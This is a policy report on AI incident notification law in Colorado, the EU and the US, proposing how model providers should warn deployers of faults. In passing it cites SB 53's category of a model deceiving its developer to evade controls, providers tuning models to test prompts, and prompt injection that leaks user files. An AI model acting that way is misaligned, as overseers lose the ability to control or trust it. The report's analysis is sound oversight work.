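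When a developer fixes a fault, it has to announce the update, but the act doesn't expressly require it to describe the fault, say when it occurred or tell deployers to review past decisions. A notice that reads "Improved handling of employment history" might satisfy the act, but an employer reading it wouldn't know that it had rejected people unfairly.

The deadline, "within a reasonable time", is also vague. It could mean a day for a dangerous fault and a month for a small one. That flexibility is sensible, but developers can only guess how long they have until a court or the attorney general interprets the phrase.

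### Who falls outside Colorado's law

A company that supplies a general-purpose model may owe no notice. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a covered system. If a software company builds the model into a hiring tool without the model provider's actual knowledge, the provider is exempt. The act also exempts technology that converses with consumers in natural language, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A provider can therefore stay outside much of the act by writing such a policy, and the exemption for uses it doesn't know about gives it some reason not to ask what its customers are building.

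Deployers will mostly get notice from the company that sells the finished hiring or lending software. That company can announce its own updates, but it may not know that the underlying model has changed.

Clinics are mostly outside the law too. Except for employment decisions, the act excludes health-care providers that operate from within Colorado and are covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, along with their contractors. It also excludes medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, and some tools that only summarise information for human review. The clinics whose summaries lost the word "not" would almost certainly have no right to a notice.

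Otherwise the law applies quite broadly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, exempt many smaller businesses. The California notices that Zweifel-Keegan describes go to consumers.

Some of Colorado's record-keeping rules would help after an incident. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and their notices to deployers for at least three years. After an adverse decision, a consumer can ask for the system's name, version number and developer, to the extent that the developer has given the deployer this information. If someone had made a fault in that version public, a rejected job applicant could then find out that the employer was using a faulty version.

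Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duty. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a developer 60 days to correct any fixable violation before suing, unless the state shows that the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. That is very little, given that the deployers the duty is meant to protect can't tell when a developer has failed to send them a required notice.

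### Unfinished rules and a court order

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says one part would clarify what developers must tell deployers about intended uses, risks, limitations and testing. Another part covers "midstream developers", companies that build somebody else's covered system into their own covered product and supply that product to others. They would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026).

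This would close part of the gap between a model and the finished product. It resembles the rule that parts distributors must pass recall notices on to retailers. But the draft, as Byte Back describes it, concerns documentation and wouldn't clearly cover an urgent warning. It also applies only where the original system is covered, so it wouldn't extend to general-purpose models that are already exempt.

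The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks for views on several more demanding ideas, including whether developers should have to disclose how they tested a system and what they found, or admit that they didn't test it. It also asks whether to prescribe a channel for telling deployers about known limitations, and which information deployers are most likely to read. The last question is worth asking, since many car owners ignore recall letters. None of these ideas would require developers to notify deployers when an incident occurs.

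A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the department held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses needed at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. The department had kept the January date and offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also objected to a presumption that deployers know where their vendors get personal data, because a business with many suppliers often can't trace it. That objection is about consumer disclosures, but it suggests that many deployers would struggle to identify the model in a product they bought.

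The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December, but the notice duty doesn't depend on them and applies from 1 January.

On 27 April 2026, the court hearing xAI's case approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested. The attorney general may not start an investigation or enforcement over any violation of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occurs no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. If the state adopted them on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January 2027, and the ruling could take months more.

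As worded, the order is not limited to violations by xAI. Whether it applies also depends on when a violation happens, so a developer that failed to send a notice in January might never be penalised, even if the state eventually won. The pause may be short. As the National Law Review notes, the replacement law dropped the discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit, which makes many of xAI's claims moot. But the docket showed no request for an injunction by mid-November, and nobody can enforce Colorado's notice duty until the court changes the order.

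### EU duties for AI systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and most of its notice duties concern the system. If a software company builds a note-taking product on a model and sells it to clinics, the software company is the provider of an AI system under the Act (the "system provider" here), and the clinics are its deployers. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the "model provider") and has separate duties. Elsewhere, this report calls the software company a deployer.

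Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform deployers of some problems. High-risk systems are mainly those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those in products already covered by EU safety law. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its system doesn't conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 20*, it must also inform distributors and, "where applicable", deployers.

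Article 20 applies when a provider has "reason to consider" that something is wrong, so a provider can't escape the duty by never formally deciding that anything is. GM put off such a decision for 20 months by keeping the ignition switch away from its recall committee. Article 20 also doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so in principle it covers deployers whose systems have the same problem but haven't yet caused harm.

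But the provider has to inform deployers only when a system breaches the Act's requirements, and a fault isn't always a breach. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a system gets one summary in 10,000 wrong but still meets the accuracy figure in its own instructions, the provider could argue that it has nothing to report. Article 20 also doesn't set a separate deadline for informing deployers or list what to tell them. When a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the article's second paragraph requires the provider to investigate immediately and inform the authorities, but the only deployer it mentions is the one that reported the problem.

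Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. Article 26 doesn't require the system provider to pass these reports on to the company that supplied the model. US law on AI has little comparable to these reporting duties.

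Under Article 73, the system provider must then report serious incidents to the national authority. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

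The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. It treats harm as indirect when, for example, a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result to choose a treatment. Harm to a patient from a summary with a missing "not" would fit that description well if the product was high-risk.

Under Article 73, the provider may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later investigation of the causes. A provider that made a central repair by overwriting the faulty version would risk breaking this rule. The rule doesn't directly help other deployers, because Article 73 doesn't require the provider or the authority to tell them about the incident.

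These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, with effect from 27 July. The duties for systems with listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Those for AI in products covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those duties start. Under the amendments, providers of high-risk systems that the EU's AI Office exclusively supervises must now report serious incidents directly to that office, according to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

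### EU duties for models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires a model provider to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, so a serious fault arguably belongs in it once the provider knows about the fault. But making a document available is different from sending a warning, and a company that read the documentation when it chose the model may never open it again. Many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

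Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, but the article does not require them to notify customers.

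The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, but a provider can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to send a first report within these limits:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
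- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also agree to tell the companies that build on their models, and other users, how to report serious incidents. Deployers can then report incidents to the model provider, but they don't have to. The code's transparency chapter commits signatories to supply further information to companies building on their models, normally within 14 days of a request, but a company has to suspect a problem before it can ask.

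The EU AI Act leaves much of the relationship between model suppliers and system providers to contracts. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs to comply. A careful software company could use that agreement to require notice of faults, but a small one is unlikely to get much more than the supplier's standard terms.

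### Frontier AI laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to the developers of the most advanced models, so they come closest to regulating the right companies. But all three require developers to report incidents to government rather than to deployers, and they concern disasters more than ordinary faults.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from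 a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon.

The missing "not" would not qualify, even after 300 patients were harmed, because those would be 300 separate events and a badly written summary isn't one of the listed kinds. Nearly every fault that an ordinary business would want to hear about would also fail to qualify.

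Even when an incident qualifies, deployers are unlikely to hear about it from the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office publishes only a yearly summary of anonymous, aggregate information. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but that report describes the model at release. One can reasonably argue for secrecy when an incident involves stolen weights or a dangerous capability, since details could help somebody repeat it. That argument is much weaker for a fault in how a model reads medical notes, but SB 53 doesn't cover such faults.

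New York's law resembles California's, with a shorter limit of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois law.

Federal proposals don't change this for now. Bills such as the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act have no legal force unless Congress passes them, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives deployers no legal right to be warned.

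### Two customer notices from outside AI law

US banks already have a right to incident notice that AI deployers lack. Since 2022, federal banking regulators have required companies that provide certain services to banks, such as payment processing, to notify each affected bank of a computer incident. The duty begins when the company determines that the incident has materially disrupted or degraded its service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The company must then notify the bank's designated contact as soon as possible, or the bank's chief executive and chief information officer if the bank hasn't named one.

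The bank must itself notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a sufficiently serious incident. As with a defective part that several carmakers use, each company has to report what it knows. The regulators first proposed that service providers notify two people at each bank immediately, but after hearing from the industry, they required notice to only one contact "as soon as possible."

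The rule covers ordinary hardware and software failures as well as cyberattacks, so it could apply to some AI faults if a model provider supplied a covered service to a bank. But it is mainly about interruptions, and AI faults often interrupt nothing. Anthropic's service stayed online during the 2025 routing error, and it is debatable whether that error would count as a material degradation. A model that dropped one "not" in 10,000 summaries would show no fault by this test.

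The service provider also only has to notify affected customers. That works for an outage, because the provider can see which banks lost service. For a rare fault in a model, a provider might take "affected" to mean customers who had reported harm, which would leave out the 312 deployers that had not reported any.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act handles this better. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, has had to inform the affected users "and where appropriate all users". Where necessary, it must also tell them how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national cybersecurity response team that received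 its report can do so.

That last provision is unusual and valuable because it lets a public body that already has the facts pass them on when it considers this proportionate and necessary. The manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, so the response team should learn of the problem quickly.

From December 2027 the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. This report goes one step further up the supply chain than the one required by Article 26 of the AI Act. Together with the duty to notify users, it could carry a warning from one product maker to the component's supplier and then to the component's other users, if the component is itself a covered product and attackers are exploiting the vulnerability.

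They apply only to security, though. A vulnerability under the Act is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A model leaking its user's files because of an instruction hidden in a web page might count, but a model dropping a word by accident doesn't. The Act also mainly covers products that a manufacturer places on the market and the remote processing they depend on. A model that a business reaches only through an API is more like a stand-alone online service, which the Act generally doesn't cover.

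### What providers' contracts promise

Where the law doesn't require notice, deployers could try to get it by contract. In their standard terms for businesses, model providers generally promise notice of two things, breaches of personal data and the retirement of models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. For model retirements, Anthropic, for example, has promised in its developer documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

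Neither data breach notices nor retirement notices have to cover an ordinary fault. A personal data breach is a breach of security, so it includes a leaked medical record but not a record that the model summarised wrongly. A provider retiring a version tells deployers when it will stop working but needn't say what was wrong with it. Service-level agreements, where a provider offers them, usually cover availability and response speed. Providers' standard terms tend to leave customers responsible for checking whether the output is accurate enough for their purpose.

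A large bank or hospital group may be able to negotiate a promise from the model provider to disclose serious faults. That would help its own users, but the other 399 customers would have no right to the same warning. The contract's confidentiality clause might also stop the bank or hospital group from sharing it with them. A deployer that bought access through a cloud company, or bought software with the model inside, may have no contract with the model provider.

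### The gap that remains

Suppose every law in the table except the repealed one already applied, and the provider of the model that drops "not" has just traced the fault. The provider supplies clinics, a law firm and several hundred other businesses, some directly and some through software companies.

In Colorado, the clinics are exempt, and the law firm's witness summaries aren't consequential decisions. California would receive no report. In the EU, if the software counted as high-risk, a clinic whose patient was harmed would have to tell the company that sold it the software. That company might then have to warn its other clinics if it had reason to think its product breached the Act. The model provider might have to report to the AI Office, but apart from keeping its documentation up to date, it would have no express duty to warn the software companies that hadn't yet seen a problem.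 Nobody would have to tell the law firm anything.

The provider does not have to tell customers about the missing "not" because the error made the model's answers occasionally wrong but involved no attack or outage. If the provider had found attackers exploiting a security hole in software it had placed on the EU market, it would have had to tell the affected users and, where appropriate, all other users. If its service to a bank had gone down for an afternoon, it would have had to tell the bank.

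No enacted law in the table requires the provider of a general-purpose model to warn every organisation using an affected version when it learns of a fault that can cause harm, whatever they use the model for and whether or not they have seen any harm. Colorado's notice to "each deployer" has nearly the right recipients, but it is required only when a covered decision-making system changes. Article 20 of the EU AI Act can apply before anyone is hurt, but only if the Act has been breached, and it usually binds a company other than the model's provider. Colorado's 2024 act would have required a warning to all other customers after one customer's report, but it covered only discrimination, and Colorado repealed it before anyone had to send a warning.

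## What should trigger a notice, who should receive it and what should it say?

A law to fill this gap would need a trigger, a list of recipients and a deadline, and each choice affects how many customers hear about a fault in time to act. A more detailed hypothetical version of the missing "not" example shows the differences.

Suppose all 400 deployers use the model to summarise conversations, some in clinics and others in law firms or call centres. The provider sells access directly to 280 of them, and the other 120 buy it through a cloud reseller, which runs the model on its own servers. On 1 March the provider updates the software that shortens long transcripts before the model reads them, and version 4.2 of the model begins to drop the word "not" from one summary in 10,000. The reseller installs the same update on 5 March. As before, about one error in 20 harms somebody, so there are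 3.3 harms a day once all 400 deployers have the fault.

### The trigger

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries. It sets out seven design choices, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, and how far a danger must have developed before anyone reports it. The scale for that last choice runs from a hazard, meaning a dangerous condition in the system, through a situation in which the hazard meets the outside world, to near misses and actual harm.

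Actual harm is the easiest trigger to define, and compulsory reporting in those industries generally applies to serious harm. But a complaint about harm seldom shows whether the model was responsible. The provider in the example normally receives three complaints a month in each of 25 categories, mostly because of problems such as bad microphones. If every complaint led to a notice, customers would get 75 notices a month and soon stop reading them.

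Near misses are much more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. In the example, 19 errors out of 20 do no harm, or about 1,900 a month. If deployers reported 1% of those, the provider would receive 19 reports, compared with the five it can expect about harm. Near misses are therefore worth collecting as evidence, but sending a notice about each one would add to the problem of too many notices.

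A statistical signal, such as the earlier alarm at eight complaints in a month, is slow, often misses real faults and goes off falsely three or four times a year. It works better as a reason to investigate than to notify customers.

Waiting for a confirmed fault avoids most false alarms, but rare faults are hard to confirm. If a model drops a "not" in one of every 10,000 summaries, a provider that tests 10,000 summaries has a 37% chance of missing the fault. It would need to test about 30,000 without finding an error to be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 10,000. A provider that wants to delay the notice can also keep testing.

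Every model also makes some mistakes, so the law has to distinguish a fault from ordinary imperfection. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, suggest replacing vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers:

- A large change in a model's capabilities or refusals leads to a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts leads to updated documentation.
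- A change to a component, such as a safety filter or the routing software, leads to a logged disclosure.

They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and acknowledge that providers could tune a model to the test prompts while it drifts elsewhere. The tests could also miss rare faults. A set of 5,000 prompts would fail to reveal the missing "not" about 61% of the time. The component trigger would do better, because the provider would have to log the software update of 1 March. Nobody would know yet that the update was faulty, but deployers would later know which date to search from.

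The most workable trigger is probably a reasonable suspicion, backed by a specific test that a provider can't easily dispute. The law could presume suspicion when two deployers report the same harmful or nearly harmful error and the provider can confirm both from its logs. Here, that means finding that the transcript contained the "not" and the summary didn't, which rules out a microphone error. If the model used to drop a "not" only once in ten million summaries, the provider would receive one such report about every three and a half years at the reporting rates above. Two in a fortnight would be strong evidence that something had changed, even for a provider watching 25 kinds of error.

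One report should be enough to trigger a notice if somebody has died or been seriously injured and the provider can reproduce the error. Faults should be judged against the model's measured error rate, because otherwise a provider could write "summaries may omit words" in its documentation and never have to announce a fault.

### When a provider counts as knowing

GM's 20-month delay is a good reason not to count the notice deadline from a formal decision. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a better starting point, which is when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, this happens once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a "reasonable degree of certainty". The information can come from any source, and Addleshaw Goddard's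 *CRA reporting obligations* gives customer complaints, messages from distributors and media reports as examples.

For AI, reasonable certainty is a little too demanding, since an early alert is meant to warn people before the provider is sure. The initial assessment also needs a time limit, or a provider could prolong it. Five working days after the provider receives a report detailed enough to check would be reasonable. If the provider hasn't ruled out a fault by then, the law would treat it as suspecting one. The provider should also be treated as knowing what its support employees and contractors know.

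Exceptions also need careful drafting. Wei and Heim describe a study of US state laws that excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that exempted "known limitations" would invite similar silence from providers.

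### The report from the deployer

The trigger depends on reports that the provider can check, so deployers have to send a record of each event instead of monthly counts. Each record needs enough detail for the provider to find the event in the logs.

Automatic monitoring can't replace these reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper's template for incident reports has several features worth copying. A reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and links it to earlier ones with an identification number. The reporter also says whether each date and number is known, estimated or unknown, and describes what the system did without explaining why. This suits a clinic that can see that the summary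 is wrong but doesn't know the cause.

For this purpose, the template needs a field for the request ID, the code that lets a provider find one exchange among millions. It also needs to define the end of an incident differently. Under the current definition, an incident ends when the system works normally again, even though the wrong summaries may still be in patients' records.

The other useful model is FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built after comparing existing forms and consulting 49 experts. Those forms ranged from seven fields to 53. FLARE-AI has only six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows or hides questions depending on earlier answers. It can also record a session identifier. A clinic's report could be about as short:

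| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and model version, as the software reports it | Notes assistant 7, model version 4.2 |
| Where the deployer buys access | The reseller |
| Date, time and request ID | 8 March, 14:10, request 83f2 |
| What the system did | Summary omitted "not" before "take with warfarin" |
| What the input contained | The word was in the transcript |
| Consequence | Harm, near miss or neither, and how certain |
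| Permission to inspect the logs | Yes, for this request |

The clinic should remove the patient's name but leave in the sentence that went wrong, or the provider will have nothing to test. If the provider doesn't keep customers' inputs, the clinic would have to send that part of the transcript.

A deployer that bought software with a model inside may need its vendor to fill in the model's version. This difficulty is probably common. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to the listed companies that supplied or used the system, and found that including the suppliers of components, such as the underlying model, added just 53 incidents to the original 1,901. Some model developers weren't listed companies, but the small number may also mean that public accounts seldom identify the model inside a product.

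Deployers may hesitate to report if the report could be used against them in court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had legal protection. A law could protect the act of reporting and the deployer's early guesses about the cause. It shouldn't protect the underlying facts, because an injured patient may need them.

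Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count one failure that recurs across many deployments of a model. Counting each clinic's case as a separate incident would hide the common cause, while counting them all as one would hide how widespread the failure is. The simplest answer is to give every event and every suspected fault its own number, then link the events to the faults. By the time the missing "not" is fixed everywhere, the record might show one fault, 400 exposed deployers, a handful of reported incidents, and estimates of 1,130 errors and 57 harms. Some early links will be wrong, so the provider must be able to split or merge them later.

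### Which versions a notice should cover

A model's name does not reliably show which customers have a faulty version. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers that offer models through an API. All nine had versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases over 19 months.

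The same version of a model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Companies that host open-weight models may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers. Only one of the seven hosts in the study, Together AI, disclosed the precision for each model.

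The notice should therefore follow the faulty part:

| Where the fault is | Who may have it |
|---|---|
| The weights of one version | Everyone running that version, including fine-tuned and downloaded copies |
| Training data or methods used for a whole family | Users of every version in the family, until tests rule some out |
| A safety filter | Customers of every model behind the filter, but not people running downloaded weights without it |
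| Serving software | Customers of every model that runs on it, with separate dates for each host |

In the example, the fault is in the serving software, so it would affect even a deployer that had pinned version 4.2, but not someone running the same weights with other software.

When the provider doesn't yet know the cause, notifying users of the whole model family would reach more affected deployers, but also many unaffected ones. A good compromise is to list each related version as affected, unaffected or still under test, and update the list as results come in. FLARE-AI already supports a software security format with similar labels.

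A notice doesn't have to describe the provider's serving software, which providers may object would reveal trade secrets. A deployer needs to know that the fault appears in long transcripts, and from which date, but not how the transcript shortener works. The provider could give the technical cause to the regulator in confidence. Some of what companies keep private is also less sensitive than it sounds. Together AI, for example, publishes its numerical precision.

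### Who should receive it

The 280 direct customers are easy to reach if each has named a contact for safety notices. The provider should also write to former customers who used the version while it was faulty. A clinic that switched to a competitor on 10 March still has nine days of summaries to check.

The 120 reseller customers are harder to notify because the provider doesn't know who they are, and the reseller may not want to share its customer list, especially with a competitor. The reseller should forward the notice unaltered within 24 hours. It would then tell the provider how many customers it had reached, without naming them. Software companies that build the model into their own products should have the same duty to their customers, since a clinic may be three contracts away from the provider.

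Resellers also need to pass customers' reports to the provider. A clinic that buys through a reseller will naturally complain to the reseller, and the provider can't investigate the complaint unless the reseller passes it on.

Services can also retire the same version on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. During those 143 days, a notice sent only to users of the provider's current models would have missed Bedrock customers still using Claude 3 Haiku.

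Companies that fine-tune a model on the provider's servers are on the provider's customer list, but their copies may behave differently from the original. The provider should send them the notice, warn them that it hasn't tested their copies, and include the test cases so they can run the tests themselves.

For downloaded weights, the provider could publish the notice, email anyone who registered, and ask the sites and hosting companies that distribute the model to display a warning next to it. Requiring more would mostly punish providers for releasing open weights. The published notice should be machine-readable, so that a company with an inventory of the models it uses can check for matches automatically.

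### How quickly, and how often

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send the authorities a 24-hour early warning, a 72-hour notification and a final report. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the early warning doesn't need a complete analysis. The manufacturer only has to indicate that it is dealing with a reportable event and name the EU countries where the product is available. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, and the report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. Weekends count toward these deadlines.

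The same stages would suit notices to deployers, but 24 hours is too short for every minor fault. Customers would also get far too many messages. Three tiers would deal with most of this:

| Tier | Typical fault | First notice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Could injure someone or cause serious loss | Within 24 hours, to a named contact | Updates at least weekly, closing report a month after the fix |
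| Standard | Could affect decisions, but serious harm is unlikely | Within five working days | One update with the fix, then a closing report |
| Minor | Awkward wording or broken formatting | Monthly digest | Nothing unless the tier changes |

The provider would have to choose the tier based on the most serious use it could reasonably foresee. For a model that summarises conversations, foreseeable uses include medicine. Any credible report of an injury should automatically move the fault into the urgent tier. Deployers could opt out of the digest but not of urgent notices.

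Sidhu and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for companies' internal alerts. They would let companies merge duplicates and rank alerts, but the rules for suppressing alerts must be open to inspection and must never hide a serious one. A provider could likewise combine three notices about the same serving fault into one, as long as the combined notice kept the highest tier.

An alert sent within 24 hours will sometimes be wrong. The provider should label it provisional and be able to withdraw it by sending the same recipients an explanation of what it found. The law should state that a provisional alert isn't an admission of liability, or the provider's lawyers will want to wait for certainty. The regulator should look at how often each provider withdraws alerts, because customers will start to ignore a provider that withdraws most of them. The regulator shouldn't aim for a rate of zero,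 since a provider that never withdraws an alert is probably waiting too long to send them.

Early details can help attackers when a fault is exploitable, such as when a certain phrase makes the model reveal other users' files, and a notice sent to 400 companies is likely to leak. For these faults, the first notice should give the affected versions and a way to reduce the risk, but leave out how to reproduce the fault until a fix is in place. Wei and Heim similarly warn that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, but they consider sharing safety hazards critical to learning. Attackers gain little from knowing that a model sometimes drops a "not", so the provider has no good security reason to withhold details about that kind of fault.

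### From first report to closing notice

On 9 March a clinic that buys through the reseller reports that a patient took a drug the doctor had ruled out. The reseller forwards the report the next day. On 11 March a law firm, a direct customer, reports a near miss in which a lawyer noticed that, according to a summary, a witness who "did not sign" a contract had signed it. Other customers have complained of bad summaries, but without request IDs. The provider confirms the clinic's and the law firm's reports from its logs, so it now has to presume a fault.

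On 12 March the provider sends a provisional alert to its 280 direct customers, and the reseller forwards it to the other 120. The alert gives the version, the symptom and a suspected start date, and advises customers to have a person check important summaries against the transcript. It doesn't give a cause or an error rate, because the provider doesn't know them yet.

Over the next five days the provider summarises 200,000 test transcripts and finds 20 dropped "nots". It traces them to the update of 1 March and restores the earlier software late on 17 March. The reseller needs until the end of 21 March. The provider's second notice might look like this:

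> **Fault 0312, second notice, 18 March (urgent, confirmed)**
>
> **Affected:** Version 4.2 was affected through our API from 1 to 17 March. It has been affected through the reseller since 5 March and still is. Version 4.1 is not affected. We are still testing version 4.3.
>
> **Symptom:** A summary leaves out the word "not" and reverses the meaning. The sentence otherwise reads normally.
>
> **Conditions:** The fault occurs mostly with transcripts longer than 3,000 words.
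>
> **Frequency:** The fault affects about 1 summary in 10,000. The true figure is probably between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 6,500.
>
> **Known harm:** One patient took a drug in error. A second customer caught the mistake in time.
>
> **What to do now:** If you buy through the reseller, switch to version 4.1 or check summaries by hand before anyone relies on them.
>
> **Fix:** We restored the earlier software on 17 March. The reseller expects to finish its fix on 21 March.
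>
> **Past summaries:** Start with those that mention drugs, allergies, consent or sworn statements. The attached tool compares each summary with its transcript. Finding no errors in a sample of a few hundred does not show that you are unaffected.

The range for the frequency is a 95% confidence interval based on the 20 errors. Deployers need it to estimate how many errors to look for. Each deployer has the fault for 17 days and produces about 28,000 summaries in that time, of which roughly three are wrong. A clinic that checked a random 500 would find no error about 95% of the time and might well conclude that it had none. Only about 24 of the 400 deployers would have no wrong summaries, although 347 would have seen no harm.

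Real notices can be much vaguer. In its September 2025 notices, Anthropic described the effect of one serving bug as "degraded output quality" in "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. A customer couldn't tell from this what to look for or how many answers to check. Anthropic was reporting a general decline in quality, though, which is harder to describe than a missing word.

On 22 March the provider confirms that the fault is gone from both services. The closing report on 21 April gives the cause, the final estimates, the result for version 4.3 and the number of deployers that have checked their past summaries. Any deployer that finds another wrong summary can still report it under the same fault number.

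### Direct notice or a clearinghouse

The provider could report to a central body that passes the information on, instead of writing to customers itself. Several proposals favour something like this. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends that companies, individuals and the public all report to independent outside organisations using a common minimum set of data. A follow-up from the Georgetown University research centre CSET sets out standard components for those reports. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a federal hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that would let companies report confidentially.

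Unlike a provider, a clearinghouse can compare reports about different providers' models, which often make the same mistakes even though providers rarely share reports. It can also accept a report from a deployer that is afraid of annoying its supplier, and remove the names before anyone else reads it.

The best-known example of confidential reporting is the system NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to NASA having no power to punish airlines, and partly to rules that mostly keep the reports from being used in enforcement. Railways tried to copy it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies may be more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

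Collecting reports from more than one source also fills gaps. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7% from other sources. A clearinghouse could combine a clinic's report with the provider's in the same way.

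But a clearinghouse doesn't know who the 400 deployers are. It would have to ask the provider and the reseller for their lists, or publish the warning and hope the right people saw it. Either would take longer than an email from the provider. A clearinghouse would also be another office to report to. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies already have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

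The Cyber Resilience Act reduces that burden with a single reporting platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer reports once, and the national response team that receives the report shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The team can delay sharing only in exceptional circumstances and on justified security grounds. The manufacturer still has to inform users itself.

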